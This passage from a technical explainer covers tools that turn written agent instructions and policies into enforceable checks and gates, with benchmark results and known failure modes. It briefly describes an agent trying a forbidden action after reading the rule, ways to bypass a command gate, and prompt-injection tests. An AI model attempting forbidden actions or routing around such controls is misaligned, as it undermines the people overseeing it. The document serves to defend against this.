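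Pan and colleagues compared three versions of each harness: the original code, the document given to Codex as ordinary instructions, and the document carried out by the runtime. All three used OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini.

| Benchmark | Original code | Document as a prompt | Document with the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 36.0% | 57.3% | 53.9% |
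| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 47.1% | 47.9% | 46.3% |

The text versions did about as well as the code or better, which is the paper's main claim. The plain prompt scored 1.6 to 4 points higher than the runtime on all three benchmarks, though that may be chance. Both text versions also had the support of Codex, a very large coded harness that the original programs didn't use.

Code scored low on Terminal-Bench because the harness had been tuned for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. To finish a task, the model had to call a completion tool, read a checklist and call the tool again. gpt-5.4-mini often wrote "DONE" instead of making the second call, so the program cancelled the completion request and repeated the loop. Of 89 runs, 66 hit the time limit, including 21 in which the agent had already solved the task. One of these lasted an hour and 186 rounds.

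A reviewer could have read the two-call rule in the code and known how the program would respond to "DONE", but not that this model would keep writing it. Workflow code that relies on a model behaving as expected therefore also needs a new review when the model changes.

To see whether the text preserved the order of work, Pan and colleagues scored how closely the steps in each run matched those of the original harness, with 1 as the highest score. The runtime scored 0.78 on the bug-fixing harness and 0.54 on the command-line one, and the plain prompt scored 0.74 and 0.53. The agents followed a recognizable version of the workflow, but an auditor couldn't assume that a run had kept to the stages in the document. Some departures were harmless. For example, an agent on a desktop task might edit a file directly where the original harness would have clicked through a program.

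The runtime lost the most information when the coordinator handed work to a child agent. On a measure of how much information survived the handoff, the runtime scored 0.32 for bug fixing and 0.55 for command-line tasks, while the plain prompt, which had no handoff, scored 1.00. If a developer told the coordinator never to publish on a Friday, the child agent that publishes might not receive the rule. Compressing the context lowered the score on desktop tasks from 44.4% to 36.1%, whereas keeping the agent's working state in files raised it to 58.3%.

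For systems in production, Pan and colleagues also advise keeping safety, permissions and evaluation in code.

### From a written workflow to explicit steps

Xu and colleagues produced their restructured workflows with ARTIC, a compiler that uses a language model to translate a written workflow into a series of small steps. Each step declares its artifacts, the named intermediate results it reads and writes. An ordinary Python program starts each step and uses its results to choose the next one. Within a step, a model still follows an instruction in English.

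In the patient referral example, ARTIC splits the choice of a care programme into three steps: calculating a risk score, checking whether the patient qualifies for complex care, and checking whether they qualify for chronic care. The complex-care step receives only the risk score and the record of recent care, so the doctor's request for chronic care can't distract the model there. The "or" in the rule is now part of the program's structure, so no model has to pick it out of a long paragraph.

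The compiler decides what to split by estimating how difficult each instruction is to follow. It counts the branches, estimates how much text the model will have to handle, and works out how much a summary would have to preserve if compaction happened partway through. At a point ℓ in the workflow, this last burden is:

p(ℓ) = Σ s(a), summed over every artifact a that a later step still needs

Here s(a) is the size of the artifact. If three results of 500, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens are all still needed, a compaction puts 6,500 tokens at risk. If the workflow uses the largest result earlier and no longer needs it by then, the figure falls to 2,500.

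Since a model writes the translation, ARTIC checks it in three ways before accepting it. First, ordinary code checks that every artifact a step reads will exist on every path to that step. This catches, for example, a workflow that retrieves the medical record only for high-risk patients but later uses it for everyone. Second, a model compares each part of the new workflow with the matching part of the original. Third, the compiler generates test cases and has a model work through each one twice, once with the original text and once with the compiled version.

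In one of these dry runs, the referral came from someone who wasn't qualified to make it. The original procedure excluded such referrals, but the compiled version checked only whether a referral existed. The compiler could locate the mistake because the two runs reached different results.

Xu and colleagues tested the compiled workflows on 488 cases from 11 domains, such as customer service and the handling of dangerous goods. They also had a coding agent turn each workflow into a Python program that could call a model. The table shows the average share of cases solved.

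| Model | Original text | Python from a coding agent | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62% | 73% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 73% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 72% | 85% |

ARTIC improves on the text by an average of 28 percentage points, and code alone doesn't explain the gain. The coding agent's programs often relied on matching keywords. This worked well for simple rules, but the programs solved at most 12% of the patient referrals, compared with between 76% and 88% for ARTIC.

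The gains in consistency across repeated runs and across models come only from the 25 patient referrals in the test. With the compiled workflow, the model got about 72% of these cases right in all ten runs, compared with 16% with the text. The direction of the effect is convincing, but 25 cases from one domain are too few to show how large it would be in others.

Compilation made results worse in one domain, warehouse inspection, where Qwen3-235B solved 80% of cases from the text and 50% with ARTIC. Xu and colleagues say all versions do poorly in domains like this one because the cases call for judgement, but that doesn't explain why the same model did much better with the text. Their explanation fits another domain better, where the model must decide whether a mismatch between a company's name and its website is a typing error or a sign of fraud. ARTIC can make that question a separate step,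 but a model still has to answer it.

### From rules to gates

Most instruction files are collections of separate rules, with little fixed order of steps to compile into code. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns such rules into checks that run while the agent works. The system first records the headings above each rule, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A model then rewrites the rule as a complete sentence and chooses a type of check, and Claude Code writes the check. The following examples are based on the instruction file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code.

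| Rule | How the system checks it | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Never use `npm run compile` | A small program stands in for `npm` and inspects each command | It blocks the command before it runs |
| Don't put parentheses around a single parameter | A query searches the parsed source code | The agent receives the file, the line and a suggested fix |
| Don't use another component's storage keys | A model reads the change | The agent receives a warning |

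The third check only warns, because a model can misjudge what a piece of code is for, and a false alarm shouldn't stop legitimate work.

On 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 repositories, agents with these checks complied with 88.3% of the constraints. Compliance was 67.0% when agents had only the written rules and 50.3% when a model reviewed their work and gave feedback. Sharma also reports that the checks didn't reduce the agents' ability to fix the bugs. Agents still failed to meet more than a tenth of the constraints, probably in part because many of the checks report a problem and leave the agent to correct it.

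Pinning a rule keeps it in the model's context after a compaction, while a blocking check works even if the model has lost the rule or, as in Dhuri's experiment, has read it and tries the forbidden action anyway. But the check covers only the actions that pass through it. A program that stands in for `npm` won't stop the agent from running the TypeScript compiler directly. For a release, the team could prevent this kind of bypass by giving the publishing credentials only to the program that performs the checks.

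### Defects in extracted rules

A gate that allows or blocks each tool call will enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a model extracts bad rules from a written policy. They tested their compiler, which produces such a gate, on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

Each compiled rule consists of a condition, the tools it applies to and the policy sentence it came from. The model has to choose conditions from a list that people prepared in advance, with code to evaluate each one. The compiler runs the extraction five times and keeps the rules that appear in a majority of runs. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that the customer agreed.

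The five runs produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop, many of them duplicates. Many could never have worked:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Nobody may use any tool before logging in, including the tool that logs them in | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands approval for a harmless lookup | A customer has to confirm before the agent can check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
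| The rule needs information that the tool call doesn't contain | A rule about reservation numbers applies to a tool that doesn't take one (invented) | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing in the system can satisfy the rule | The customer must log in, but no tool for that exists | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the compiler can't narrow it | A ban with no particular action attached (invented) | 11 | 2 |

These defects affected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. After candidates were repaired, rejected or merged as duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Ordinary code found every defect in the table by comparing each candidate with the list of tools. A stronger model didn't remove the need for this check. When Yu and colleagues used one for the airline policy, it produced a login rule that would have refused every call to all 14 tools.

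These checks can miss faults that involve more than one rule. Two rules can each be sound and still create a deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. The checks also can't detect a working rule that doesn't match the policy. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending a request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

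Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded sessions from an agent without a gate. In the sessions where the agent had succeeded, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay requires no new model calls and produces the same result every time. It is much better at exposing rules that block too much than rules that block too little, because a useless rule that never fires looks the same as a good rule that the agent never broke.

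Yu and colleagues measured the gate's effect by checking the agents' actions against a separate set of handwritten rules, since scoring the gate with its own rules would be circular. Among calls that changed something, such as a booking or an order, the violation rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. The airline agent made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but its task success rate went from 39.2% to 47.6%. The retail agent's rate went from 52.4% to 50.2%, and chance could explain either difference in success.

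Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two sentences of the policy that the compiler had never turned into rules. Someone reading only the gate would have had no reason to suspect that these rules were missing.

Strict gates can also block a lot of legitimate work. In a test of prompt injection in a simulated Slack workspace, correcting one faulty rule reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none. But the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the corrected rule blocked any message or change whose target the user hadn't named.

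### Rules that already have a control

Some written rules don't need a compiler because the harness already has a setting for them. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) checked 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files for matching settings in Claude Code. A match had to be available without writing code, for example as a permission rule or a sandbox setting.

Only 4.4% of the rules had a built-in control that covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and who has to approve it. Two security practitioners set this standard by labelling 180 sample passages and settling their disagreements. A model that also accepted partial matches put the share at 16.6%. The search for rules in the files missed about a third of them, so the true share could differ somewhat.

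The instruction "Do not run rails credentials" can be replaced by a permission rule in Claude Code that blocks that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" can't, because permission rules match commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit. A permission rule also can't replace "Run npm publish only when cutting a release", because it can block the command every time but can't make the block depend on whether a release is under way.

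Developers cannot easily distinguish these cases by a rule's wording, since a "never" is not reliably more enforceable than an "always" or a "do not". Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because the developer writes a rule and gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

A team could also enforce many of the rules outside the 4.4% with code, by writing a hook or installing a secret scanner, and Yan didn't check which projects had done so. "Always ask before publishing" is one of the easier rules to enforce. A permission rule that makes Claude Code ask a person before every `npm publish` would cover it, as long as the agent has no other way to publish.

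### Which rules code can check

Systems that learn rules automatically have to decide how to check each one. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for coding agents. It uses ordinary code for only three kinds of check: whether a reply contains certain fields, whether it stays within a word limit, and whether one value equals another. The rule must also apply everywhere and have no exceptions.

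If a rule requires interpretation, TellOnce has a model judge the agent's work against written criteria. If the rule is clear but no check for it passes testing, TellOnce gives it to the agent only as guidance. If the rule's meaning is unclear, TellOnce leaves it inactive.

Three kinds of coded check is very few, and ContextCov covers much more by searching parsed source code. How many rules code can check therefore depends partly on how much engineering somebody is willing to do. It also depends on what the system records. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a user wants the agent to preserve comments that explain why a workaround exists. To judge an edited file, the checker needs the text of the old comment. If nobody recorded it, the verdict is "unknown", which TellOnce doesn't treat as compliance.

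Rules therefore fall into three groups: those ordinary code can check, those that need a model's or a person's judgement, and those that leave no evidence to check. The release procedure has rules of the first two kinds, and the last two rows add common types of rule that it lacks.

| Rule | What can check it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run `npm test` and stop if it fails | Code | The exit code for the exact version about to go out |
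| Never publish on a Friday | Code | A clock and an agreed time zone |
| Always ask before publishing | Code if approval has a fixed form, otherwise judgement | A typed "yes", or the whole conversation |
| Write a short summary of the changes for users | Code for the length, judgement for the content | The notes and the list of changes |
| Never put customer secrets in logs | Code for known formats such as card numbers, judgement for the rest | The text of the logs |
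| Think about existing customers before choosing a version number | Nothing can check it directly | A record of what the agent considered, which doesn't exist |

A rule can change groups if the team records more. For example, scripts that measure compliance from commits often can't detect whether a linter ran, but a log of tool calls shows it. A team can also rewrite a rule so that following it produces evidence. The rule "List any change that could break a customer's software" produces a list that somebody can compare with the code. The list can't prove that the agent thought about customers, but it is probably what the team needed.

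Model judges help with the middle group, but many violations remain. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 29 preferences taken from one person's past corrections. The models followed 31.6% of the preferences with no rules, 54.0% with the relevant rules in the prompt, and 70.1% when the system also checked the work against explicit criteria.

In a larger test with simulated users, checking and repair clearly helped on one benchmark, where the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers that violated a preference fell from 49.8% to 34.7%, but made very little difference on the other. GPT-6 Luna did both the checking during the task and the scoring afterwards, so if it misread a preference the same way both times, the error wouldn't appear in the results.

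### Whether compilation only moves the problem

One objection to all these compilers is that a model still has to interpret the text, only earlier, and a misreading then becomes a rule that the agent can't override. The reversed rule about overdue bills is one example. ContextCov provides a subtler one, in which the compiler turned a description into a prohibition. The lines that Sharma quotes from VS Code's file describe what four subdirectories of the `workbench` folder contain. The compiled rule allows files only in those four, although Sharma's own scenario has existing code in a fifth, `common`.

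The reply is that an early misreading is easier to catch and fix. A reviewer can read the list of four permitted folders, notice that `common` is missing and add it before any agent works under the rule. If the reviewer misses it, the gate makes the same mistake every time, so somebody will soon notice. When an agent works directly from the instruction file, the model interprets the text again in every run, and its interpretation may change without anyone noticing.

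Compiled rules can also be tested before use. TellOnce writes three to nine examples for each check, covering compliance, violation and cases where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. The system then runs the check on all of them and rejects it if there is a single disagreement.

This is a good reply, but its strength depends on where the tests come from. If a model writes both the check and the examples, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. Suppose a clinic uses "recent" to mean the past month and a model interprets it as the past year. ARTIC's two dry runs could then match and both be wrong. Recorded sessions are more independent because nobody produced them to test the rule, but they cover only situations that have already come up. Someone who knows the policy still has to read the compiled rules, which is manageable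 when there are ten and each quotes its source. That person also has to read the policy itself to find sentences that never became rules.

Compilation also can't settle what an ambiguous policy means. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes anything. If a customer says "yes" to a list of three changes, the gate from Yu and colleagues counts that as approval for the first change and requires further confirmation for the other two. A model they used to audit their scoring often counted one "yes" as approval for the whole list. Without a gate, 66.3% of the agent's changes violated the policy on the stricter reading, compared with 36.8% on the looser one.

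The compiler had to choose one of these readings, and the airline might have preferred the other. But the choice is now written down in one place, where the airline can find and change it. The release team would have to make a similar choice about "get 2.4 out today". If its gate accepts only a typed "yes" in answer to a prompt from the harness, the earlier message doesn't count as approval, whichever model the team uses.

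The team would then have its policy in two places. If somebody edits the instruction file to allow urgent fixes on Fridays, the old gate will keep blocking them until the team recompiles the rule. ContextCov reduces this risk by giving each rule an identifier calculated from its text and headings, so the system can detect outdated checks. Checks that call a model need more upkeep, because a new version of the judge can change their verdicts even if the rule hasn't changed. The team would have to rerun its test examples whenever it changed the judge.
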